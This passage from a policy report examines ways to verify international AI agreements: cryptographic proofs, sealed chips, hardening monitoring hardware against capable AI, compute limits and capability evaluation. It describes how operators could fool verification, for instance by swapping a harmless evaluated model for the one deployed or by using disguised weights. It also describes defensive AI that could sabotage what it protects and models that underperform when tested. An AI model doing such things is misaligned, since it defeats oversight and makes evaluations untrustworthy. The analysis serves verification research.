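Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips, and used it to predict a full pass through a model with 4 billion weights. A verifier might therefore not need the same type of chip as the operator. When results can be matched exactly, the check is pass or fail. These experiments covered inference, though, and repeating a training run exactly across thousands of chips is harder.

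### Sealed chips

Confidential computing lets the verifier skip the re-run. The program runs in a sealed part of the chip (a trusted execution environment). The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and vouches for the matching public key. When a program starts, the chip takes fingerprints of the code and the weights, which it decrypts only inside the sealed area. It then uses its secret key to sign a statement linking the fingerprints to the result, and the verifier checks the signature with the public key.

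The fingerprints can also show whether the model that was evaluated is the one later deployed. An operator might submit a harmless model for evaluation and deploy a different one. To prevent this, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking that the sealed environment contains the same code and weights during evaluation and deployment.

The method is fast, but Xia and colleagues point out that it requires trust in the chip's maker and in the design of the sealed area. A Chinese verifier inspecting Nvidia chips would have to trust an American company. The operator also has physical access to the chips, so the chips' signing keys are at the same risk as those in chips that report their location. But according to Shavit, most physical attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide, so inspectors might discover them by examining a random sample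 of chips.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator prove mathematically that the declared program gave the declared result, without revealing the weights or any other private data. It doesn't require a trusted chip. The proof is usually small, and anyone can check it.

To make a proof, the operator rewrites the run as a very long list of equations in whole-number arithmetic and commits to the weights and intermediate values. The operator can then use sumcheck to prove that the matrix multiplications are correct. For steps that are awkward to write as equations, the operator proves that each input-output pair appears in a table of permitted pairs. In many systems the operator derives the random challenges from a hash of its own commitments, so the verifier doesn't need to take part in making the proof.

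All this work falls on the operator. AI chips are fast because they use short, imprecise numbers, while some proof systems need exact numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For a single fine-tuning step (a small round of extra training) on a model with 7 billion weights, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, although one chip can process them a layer at a time. Xia and colleagues collect these costs from the developers of several systems:

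| System | What it proves | Model size | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 |
| DeepProve | A complete generated text | 270 million weights | Up to 86 tokens a minute on an ordinary server |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 |
| Attestable | A generated text | 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second on one H100 |

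The systems use different hardware and security settings, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Attestable's figure is by far the fastest, but it comes from the company's own blog post and hasn't been peer reviewed.

Xia and colleagues also ran several systems. With zkLLM, proving one layer of a model with 7 billion weights took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. VeriLoRA's developers report that proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it, but Xia and colleagues measured roughly 5,000 to 11,000 times for the 7-billion-weight model. Even at 1,000 times, proving every step of a three-month training run would take the same chips 250 years.

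An operator can greatly reduce proving time by proving only part of a run. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to the whole run but reveals only the values along particular paths through the network. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes, and its assurance is statistical because it covers only part of the run.

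*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a finished model, to which the operator has already committed, reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. It doesn't prove the training steps, so the proving time doesn't depend on how long training lasted. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. Such a proof would be little use for enforcing a compute cap, however, because it doesn't show how much computation produced the model.

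*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs covering training hide the data and the model but reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

Xia and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the operator commits to everything during the run and later proves only a random sample. The 300-segment calculation would still apply, with a proof replacing the re-run on a trusted machine. For fine-tuning, one system they describe already commits to intermediate values and re-runs samples in trusted hardware, which makes training 11% to 36% slower. Replacing those re-runs with proofs is still a research problem.

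### The 2026 pilots

Two organisations are testing parts of this on real hardware. The engineering firm amodo is building a pilot recomputation system that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on ways to erase a chip's memory and analyse its power use. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguards, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones. Such systems might eventually prove, for example, that a data centre is only running finished models or that a training run follows agreed code and data.

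amodo's account of the two projects gives no results from either. The published experiments on DiFR and exact recomputation tested individual components, which is easier than defending a whole data centre against its owner. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes for verifying inference would probably be ineffective at slowing training. A later edit is more hopeful, and judges that stronger versions are feasible on short notice.

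### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof covers only the statement that the software checks. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues adapted for their measurements, changing the weights alone did not make the check fail, because the code didn't tie the weights' values to the claim. Programmers can fix that mistake, but a correct proof can also be misleading. Xia and colleagues cite a 2026 attack by Gong, Liu and Li, in which a provider chooses weights that make an apparently large model do the work of a much smaller one. The proof still passes because the declared model did run.

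For the bioweapon clause, these tools can prove that the model now in use took an agreed test, but not that the test would have exposed the ability. Similarly, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, even with proof that a training run stayed under a compute cap, somebody still has to work out whether keeping to the cap addresses the danger that led the parties to agree on it.

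## Keeping simple checks secure against stronger AI

A verifier may need frontier AI to protect a simple check from tampering, even when it doesn't need frontier AI to run the check. A meter or a hash function works the same way however capable the model on the servers is, but its results are reliable only if nobody has interfered with the equipment. A state with frontier AI may be able to interfere in ways that a verifier without it would not detect.

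### What the verifier has to defend

Even a simple meter contains a chip and built-in software (firmware), and must transmit its readings. An opponent could look for mistakes in the firmware, hide a change in the chip's design, or alter the device on its way from the factory. Security engineers can usually trust at least one of the companies involved. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier may not be able to, because a government could get the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the data centre operator and the users to work together against the verifier.

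How hard a device is to secure depends largely on who owns it. Security features inside the inspected party's own AI chips are the hardest to defend. The verifier can choose suppliers it trusts for its own meters and computers. It can also run the same calculation on machines from several suppliers and compare the results, which would expose a hidden fault in one of them unless the suppliers had coordinated.

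The verifier can fix flaws in most software by updating it, but manufacturers often make a chip's first start-up instructions permanent. If those instructions contain a flaw, the verifier has to replace the chip or stop relying on it.

### The argument that highly capable AI would defeat verification

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart make this argument in an appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They start from a 2024 classification of the attackers an AI data centre might face. The top category is an operation by a leading state, comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Very few organisations can mount such an operation today. Once AI systems are about as good as human experts, these operations could become far more common, and the largest might use 100,000 AIs.

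A job that takes a thousand people three years would take 100,000 AIs about 11 days, if they worked at the same pace and could divide it perfectly. Some jobs don't divide that well, because somebody still has to get near a guarded device or wait for a laboratory to examine a chip. But workers searching software for mistakes can each take a different part of the code, so the extra labour probably threatens software first.

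Scher and Thiergart accept that defenders could use the same AI and could update some mechanisms as threats change. But they worry that many mechanisms rely on hardware, which takes years to replace. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to build monitoring features into all the leading AI chips. It would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for newer chips to make the old ones useless for frontier development. Over the total of 3.7 to 7.9 years, attackers could acquire several generations of better AI. Separate devices that inspectors attach to existing chips would be quicker to introduce, and presumably quicker to replace.

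According to the appendix, cryptography might also fail, since future computers might break even the methods now being designed to resist quantum computers. Harack and colleagues are less worried. They expect the particular algorithms will have to change, but the basic techniques will still work and will cost little compared with running AI.

Defensive AI might not be trustworthy either. If its goals differ from its operators', it could sabotage the system it is meant to protect. A superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability, might also invent a way to make advanced chips without the factories that inspectors watch. The agreement would then fail even if every meter worked. Scher and Thiergart consider it "likely futile" to design mechanisms now that would withstand superintelligence.

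This conclusion rests on reasoning about scale, since nobody has tested a verification device against AI of that kind. A verifier with its own frontier AI wouldn't necessarily be safe either. If attack becomes much easier than defence, having AI as capable as the attacker's won't be enough to protect it. The appendix supports reaching an agreement early more strongly than it supports giving the verifier a frontier model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, includes a similar warning that monitoring becomes harder the longer AI advances before an agreement takes effect.

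### The flaws that AI found in 2026

AI is already good at finding mistakes in software. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began giving selected organisations an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own code. Anthropic reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered serious.

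Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the model, but outsiders have checked part of it. Six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, examined 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as serious. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% were both real and serious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that the model is better at finding flaws than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. If he is right, more attackers could find flaws in a verifier's equipment, but the verifier could also search for them without the newest model.

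Repairs have been much slower. The people who maintain the software had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and some fixes may have gone uncounted, but Anthropic also says that maintainers are overloaded. Some have asked it to send reports more slowly.

A treaty device would have a further source of delay. In Petrie and Aarne's proposed design, a monitoring processor accepts an update only if enough of the parties named in advance have approved it. This stops one side from secretly making a change, but a state with a say over updates could also delay a repair by withholding approval. Until the repair arrived, the verifier would have to treat the device's readings as suspect.

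### Small designs that both sides can examine

Browsers and operating systems are enormous programs with many functions, so their record may overstate the danger to a meter. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and people have found over 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. Baker and colleagues suggest that a system built only for verification could leave out most of that code. They note that some existing hypervisors, which keep programs on the same machine separate, have only tens of thousands of lines. One security expert they interviewed was confident that such a hypervisor would be suitable for high-stakes work after a thorough audit.

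Auditors need to see the design, confirm that the real device matches it, test it for weaknesses and fix any they find. For advanced chips, confirming the match is the hardest part. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine them all without destroying the chip. Inspectors can destroy a random sample, but they will probably miss a single altered chip, which is enough for some kinds of cheating.

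Simpler, older chips are easier to examine, so a verifier could use them to monitor faster chips that it doesn't trust. The two sides could also design and build the monitoring hardware together, but this takes time. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, they relied partly on equipment for checking missiles as they left a factory. Work on that equipment had begun years before the treaty was signed.

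In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust. Their proposed device would sit between a data centre and the outside world, fingerprint all the data going in and out, and send only the fingerprints to the verifier. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, would give the operator an exact copy of the signal, so the operator could confirm that no secrets were leaving with the fingerprints. The verifier could later ask for the original data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility check it.

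They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device is only a design so far, and it depends on inspectors making sure that no data can bypass it. Each side still needs some components that it trusts, though the other side doesn't have to trust them.

A drawback of opening a design to both sides is that the inspected party's AI can study it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) nevertheless concludes that monitoring devices would have to be fully open for everyone to trust them. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details and keeping others secret, so that a cheater would have to worry about unknown checks. Secrecy may be a useful extra, but it is risky as the main defence when the device sits in the inspected party's building for years.

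### Proving that software has no mistakes

If a program is small enough, engineers can write an exact description of what it should do and prove mathematically that it always does so. This method, which is better than searching for flaws, is called formal verification in computer science and is unrelated to verifying compliance with treaties.

The best-known example is seL4, the core of a small operating system. The seL4 project explains that its proof of correctness rules out whole classes of common programming errors. The proof took about 11 person-years for some 10,000 lines of code, but AI may reduce the labor this kind of work requires. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that combines language models with conventional proof software and proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a test based on seL4. Because people had already proved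 seL4 correct, this result shows that AI can repeat much of the work, but not that it can handle a new device alone.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) are using AI agents to verify another small operating system. Their proofs account for detailed hardware behaviour, including interruptions and power failures. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI coding agents could make such proofs practical on a large scale.

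Like cryptographic proofs, these proofs are much easier to check than to find. An ordinary program can check every step, so the verifier needs AI only to find the proof, and could even accept one written by a rival's AI. The fourth premise of the case for frontier AI, that a verifier must control its own AI, therefore doesn't hold for this task.

The weak points are whatever the proof leaves out. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, lists the assumptions its proof depends on, including the correctness of about 600 lines of low-level code. The description of what the program should do can also be incomplete, so a program that meets it perfectly may still lack a protection its users expected. People from both sides would have to read that description carefully. People also need to check the work of AI that examines chip designs. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan,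 Hasan and Alam, 2026) finds that AI can speed up much of this work but stresses that engineers must still confirm its results through simulation and formal reasoning.

### How long the verifier needs the AI

If there is no proof that a device is secure, the verifier has to search it for flaws, and it matters whose AI does the searching. Engineers can confirm any flaw that a borrowed model reports. But if the model reports none, the device may be secure, the model may have missed a flaw, or the lender may have set it up to hide one. An inspected party has good reason to report a flaw that would let the verifier spy on it, but not one that would help it cheat. The verifier therefore needs a lender that wants the device to be secure, or several lenders that are unlikely to collude.

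Lending on this scale is practical. In June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would give about 150 more organisations access to its unreleased model. But Anthropic chooses who takes part, and an international body would want a firmer right to access.

The verifier would also need access to frontier AI more than once, because it would have to test its equipment again whenever a much better model appeared. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. The two searches covered different versions and may have involved different amounts of effort, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the model. They still suggest that next year's best AI could find flaws in a device that today's best AI missed. Between tests, a small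 device with fixed software would need no frontier AI.

The verifier's office computers handle email, store findings and receive frequent updates, so any audit of them soon goes out of date. If the verifier needs the newest AI continuously for defence, it is most likely to need it there. The verifier could reduce that need by keeping its most sensitive records on machines with no outside connection.

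### When nobody trusts the devices

Layers of checking back each other up reliably only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose that network taps, records kept by chips, and staff interviews each have a 30% chance of missing a violation. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But if the taps and chips share software and an attacker uses a flaw in it to defeat both, only the interviews are left, and the chance of missing the violation rises to 30%. An attacker with very capable AI might defeat both technical layers even without shared software. Layers that depend on people or direct physical inspection are therefore more valuable than their accuracy alone would suggest.

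Inspectors can't examine millions of chips often enough to replace electronic monitoring. Harack and colleagues think inspectors could check each data centre thoroughly once, then return for repairs, challenge inspections and random visits. Inspectors would mostly see the building's layout, equipment and cables, so states should find these visits easier to accept than inspections of missile sites were.

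Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that, even without an attack, states may stop relying on monitoring if they think subversion is likely enough. They could then let each other see all the work on their chips, which would expose their secrets. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power. The draft treaty's commentary recommends that states start with roughly these measures, either keeping inspectors permanently on site or switching the chips off, because today's remote monitoring probably has flaws that chip owners could exploit.

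Checking whether chips are switched on requires no AI. But switched-off chips can't run even permitted models, and Barnett expects the loss of income from those models to make restraint much more expensive.

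## Limits on inputs in place of limits on capabilities

The first premise of the case for frontier AI is that the agreements worth having limit what AI can do. This would be false if states could remove most of the danger by limiting chips, computation or training methods instead.

### Three kinds of rule

An input rule limits the chips, training compute, data or training code a developer can use to make a model. A capability rule limits what the finished model can do. A conduct rule requires the developer to do something, such as run agreed tests before release or keep certain safeguards switched on.

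| Rule | Example | Ease of checking | Closeness to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | No training run above 10²⁵ FLOP | Easiest, because the verifier compares a number with a limit | Distant, because compute only roughly predicts what a model can do |
| Conduct | No release until two outside teams have run agreed tests | Moderate, because the verifier needs access to staff, records and working systems | Depends on how good the tests and safeguards are |
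| Capability | No model that gives substantial help in making a biological weapon | Hardest, because the verifier has to find out what the model could do for a skilled user | Closest |

Rules about training data can target a particular danger more closely than compute limits, which apply equally to a chatbot and a model of viral genes. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, combined the two. Developers had to report most models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the threshold was only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A verifier can search a declared dataset for forbidden material, but a model might still work out a dangerous procedure from permitted textbooks.

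Inspectors can check compliance with many conduct rules by watching people work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing them inside laboratories and data centres, where they could question employees and examine equipment, as inspectors do at nuclear power plants and banks. Inspectors without a model of their own could confirm that a developer ran the agreed tests, but not that the tests were good enough.

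Drafters can also use an input to decide which models a conduct rule covers. The EU's AI Act does roughly this by placing extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If a rule kept all models above that limit offline, instead of those with dangerous cyber skills, nobody would have to test for the skills. Such a rule would be a counterexample to the first premise, as long as models below the limit are not dangerous.

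### What arms-control treaties counted

Arms-control treaties have often limited only what the parties could count. The 1963 test ban, for example, did not cover underground nuclear tests, because they were difficult to detect.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each navy's total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. The United States and others had to scrap dozens of large warships. But the treaty set no total for cruisers, only a maximum size and gun calibre for each ship, and the navies then competed to build cruisers of the maximum size.

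In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers each had for long-range ballistic missiles. Satellite images showed missile silos and submarines, but not how many warheads each missile carried. Both sides fitted more warheads to their missiles, so their arsenals grew while their launchers stayed within the limits. The START treaty of 1991 dealt with this by limiting each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. It attributed an agreed number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could check some of the missiles.

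The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around "significant quantities" of nuclear material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These are roughly the amounts at which the agency can't rule out that a state could make a bomb. They don't account for the bomb's other parts or the work of designing it. They also depend on assumptions about the designers' skill. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and more advanced designs can work with less.

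A compute limit has the same weakness as these measures, since developers will put their effort into whatever it leaves uncounted. It also has no known physical basis. Physics restricts how little plutonium a bomb can contain, and the significant quantities have stayed useful for decades, but nobody knows of a similar minimum for the compute needed to train a dangerous model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that people learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that far more efficient training methods are possible.

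### How a compute limit loses its meaning

As training methods improve, a model of a given ability takes less compute to train, so a fixed compute limit allows more capable models over time. This progress can be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the average rate.

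Developers can also get more from a finished model by running it for longer. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 2% of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

A model's training compute is the same whether it makes one attempt at a task or 100. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when a model answers in a single pass may take only 10²⁴ if the model can reason at length and try repeatedly. The reduction will vary with the task. None of the existing legal thresholds that the paper compares attaches any duty to inference.

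*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance. But a training run ends with a final compute total, whereas inference continues as long as people use the model, and an operator could divide one large task into many small ones. Barnett offers some reassurance, because a model that needs a great deal of inference to become dangerous can get it only from large clusters, which inspectors may already be watching. Inspectors would then have to check what operators use finished models for, as well as whether they are training new ones.

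A developer can also use computation that someone else has already done. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one and acquires some of its abilities. The small model's own training compute may be well below the limit, and the compute that produced the stronger model doesn't count unless the rule includes it. Fine-tuning an existing model takes even less compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

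Spreading training over many sites makes a run harder to detect. It doesn't reduce the compute that a model needs, so a compute limit still corresponds to the same level of capability. Some newer training methods make distributed runs more practical because the sites have to exchange less data. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or having internet providers look for the traffic that such a run would produce, although a competent state might disguise that traffic.

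### Two years of progress under a fixed limit

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ / *r*² FLOP two years from now. The last column below shows how long 1,000 H100 chips would need for a run of that reduced size at 40% utilisation. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them almost eight years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute for the same ability after two years | Time on 1,000 H100s |
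|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 320 days |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 days |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 19 hours |

The 3× rate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), whom Scher and colleagues cite. They measured how much compute language models from 2012 to 2023 needed to predict text at a given level of accuracy. The requirement halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), which is equivalent to a yearly gain of 2.8×, with a range from 1.8× to 5.3×. Over two years, that range alone would put the new requirement between 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Predicting text is also only an indirect measure of the abilities relevant to an agreement.

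The 60× rate is the top of Barnett's range of estimates for how much the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. The bottom is 3×, and an intermediate case of 6× is slightly above Ho and colleagues' interval. The twentyfold difference between the highest and lowest yearly rates becomes 400-fold after two years. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to include. Matching an ability is easier than achieving it first, because the later developer can copy published methods and learn from the earlier model's outputs. An estimate that includes these advantages will be higher than one that isolates better algorithms.

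The rate of progress determines how long a compute limit can remain useful. If the compute needed for an ability fell steadily by 3× a year, one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over eight years. At 6× a year, the same drop would take about five years, and at 60×, just over two. Barnett expects compute controls to become infeasible if progress continues until a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

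### A draft treaty that also limits research

Scher and colleagues try to prevent this erosion by limiting research as well as compute. Their draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China. A technical body would run the checks, and an executive council, initially made up of only those two states, would oversee that body. They aim to stop progress towards artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

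The draft treaty bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the first limit. Many of them have published weights, so the treaty could not stop people from using them, only from making large changes to them. The second limit would still allow much ordinary fine-tuning, since 10²³ FLOP is 1% of the compute used to train a 10²⁵ FLOP model.

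Developers would have to declare any run above 10²² FLOP in advance and show the technical body their code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would also check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Developers could train freely below 10²² FLOP.

States would have to declare and monitor any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using a fast number format at 50% utilisation, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The two limits therefore seem well matched to the size of an unmonitored cluster as long as training methods stay roughly as they are. In the 60× case, such a cluster could complete the equivalent of today's 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 20 days. A hundred of these clusters working together could also reach 10²⁴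 FLOP in about a week if they lost no efficiency. The draft forbids networking them in this way, but inspectors would have to discover the network before they could enforce the ban.

The restrictions on research are meant to prevent such gains. They cover methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs, methods for training outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. A division of the technical body, with a representative from each member state, would decide whether each restricted activity was banned or only monitored. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

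The division would have to decide what counts as "significantly" and "dramatically". Suppose a hospital's researchers find a way to train a diagnostic model with a fifth of the usual compute. Whether they may publish it depends on whether it would also work for general-purpose models. To find out, the division could train two small general-purpose models, one with the old method and one with the new, and compare how much compute each needed to reach the same score. This test would require machine-learning experts and some chips, but no frontier model. However, methods that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones, and some that fail on small models may work on large ones.

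The approved list makes an inspector's job easier, because the inspector only has to check whether a technique is on the list, not how well it works. The list could also exclude distillation, since the draft covers ways of generating training data. But a developer could disguise a new technique in complicated code, and an inspector might want a capable AI's help to find it. The list covers only methods that change a model's weights. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on better inference, but someone who discovers a better way to prompt an old model doesn't need a training run, so there may be nothing for an inspector to approve.

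To find secret research, the coalition would rely on interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and auditors placed inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Interviewing a few thousand people about their work is practical. But a handful of researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, concedes that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI could do the research itself.

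### Who decides when to lower the limit

Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue despite the ban, so their draft lets the technical body change the limits. If waiting would be dangerous, the body's director can lower a limit immediately for 30 days. The change then lapses unless the executive council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it.

To decide whether a limit needs changing, the technical body would test models that developers had trained legally. These tests would show what a given amount of compute could now produce. The body would also track new prompting methods that get more out of old models. An inspector could still enforce the limit by counting, but choosing the number would depend on capability evaluations.

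How much AI those evaluations need depends on whether the agreement stops frontier AI from advancing or lets it continue. Under the draft, new models would start out less capable than the best existing ones, which people could continue to run. The technical body could therefore download AI at least as strong as most of the models it was testing, or borrow it from members. An agreement that let developers train ever larger models under supervision would be harder to maintain. Its evaluators would have to judge each new generation of frontier models to decide how far the limit could safely rise, so their tools would have to keep improving.

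In either case, the technical body would see only what developers declared. If one state secretly found a much more efficient training method, tests on everyone else's models would not reveal it. A frontier model would help little here, because the body would have no evidence for the model to analyze.

States could avoid regular testing by agreeing on a schedule in advance. The limit might fall by a factor of three every year unless they all decided otherwise. But if the true rate were 6× a year, the limit would be four times too high after two years, and if it were 60×, the limit would be 400 times too high. A faster schedule would be safer, but it would soon forbid harmless models, and the states that wanted to train them would ask for evidence that the cuts were necessary.

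The veto makes that evidence important. A state asked to give up profitable training runs will want to know why, and it may not believe results that only its rival's AI could produce. The two sides could reduce this problem by choosing the tests together and running them on a machine they both trust. They would still need to agree on which result would justify a lower limit, preferably before either knew whose models the limit would affect.

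### The case for input rules

Despite these problems, an input rule can stop a dangerous model from being made, while a capability rule applies only once there is a model to test. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. By the time evaluators find that a model is dangerous, someone could already have copied it. Barnett notes that the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and that a state might be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy. The model could also run on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. For dangers of this kind, a crude limit before training may protect people better than an accurate test afterwards.

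A numerical limit also leaves less to argue about. If an inspector finds a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the limit is 10²⁴, the operator can't reply that the inspector used the wrong prompts or misjudged the model's answers. The parties could still dispute how to count operations in different number formats, which the draft's definitions are meant to settle.

The main objection is that the amount of compute may be a poor guide to the danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism applies most strongly to a limit that nobody revises or that is meant to separate safe models from dangerous ones exactly. States can allow for some error by setting the limit well below the level they consider dangerous, as Scher and colleagues do. But a lower limit forbids a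 larger number of useful models and requires inspectors to find smaller clusters.

The first premise is therefore too strong. States can write a worthwhile agreement that never mentions capabilities, and inspectors can enforce it by counting and by comparing code with a list. However, states cannot leave the limit unchanged for long. If they revise it once a year, they need good evidence about capabilities only that often and can take weeks to gather it, perhaps with borrowed AI. Under a capability rule, they would need that evidence for every model they had to clear.

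## What it takes to measure a dangerous capability

An agreement may call for evidence about capabilities once a year or for every new model. The second premise of the case for frontier AI is that producing this evidence requires drawing out a model's full ability. Judging by recent evaluations, much of that work depends on access, money and human experts, although some of it gets harder as models improve.

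### The right model and the right test

An evaluation is authentic if the evaluators tested the right model in the way they declared, and effective if the test measures the ability in question. If a developer submits an older, weaker model, the evaluation isn't authentic. If the evaluators give the right model badly designed tasks, the evaluation can be authentic but isn't effective.

Signed chip records and cryptographic proofs can help with authenticity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats authenticity as a fairly narrow technical problem, but describes effectiveness as a long-term scientific effort. Evaluators have to decide which properties matter, build tests for them and get the model to do its best. They may lack the money or access, or the technique that would bring out an ability may not exist yet. According to the paper, proof that evaluators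 had drawn out enough of a model's ability would be desirable, but may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

### What successes and failures prove

If a model breaks into a test network once, and the evaluators confirm that it didn't cheat, they have a lower bound on its ability.

A failure proves much less. Suppose a model fails at a task 30 times out of 30. A model that succeeded on 10% of its attempts would do this with probability

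0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%,

so the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 10%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, and it takes about 300 failures in a row to bring it down to 1%.

A 10% success rate may still be dangerous, because a user who can try ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Any upper limit that a test places on the success rate also applies only to the prompts, tools and running time that the evaluators used. Repeating the test can't show how the model would perform with better prompts and tools or more time. To establish a limit for every set-up, the evaluators would have to rule out improvements that they haven't thought of. Models may also perform below their ability when tested, so a finding of "not capable" may show only that the model did not display the ability.

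### The parts of an evaluator's capability

Evaluators need several things to get a model's best performance and recognise it. A verifier can obtain most of them without building a frontier model:

| Part | What it is for | How a verifier can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the inspected model | Running the model without its safety restrictions, reading its reasoning, training it further | Law, or the developer's consent |
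| Running budget | Letting the model work long enough to finish hard tasks | Money |
| Tools and scaffolding | Giving the model memory, software and a way to act | Engineers, and the developer's knowledge of what suits the model |
| Domain experts | Choosing realistic tasks and judging the results | Money and time, plus security clearances for secret subjects |
| Hard tasks with known answers | Finding the point at which the model starts to fail | Experts' time, which costs more as models improve |
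| AI of its own | Helping to write tasks, search for better prompts and grade answers | Building, buying or borrowing it |

### Settings that change the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the benchmark's makers reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the tests used different harnesses. A harness, or scaffold, is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions.

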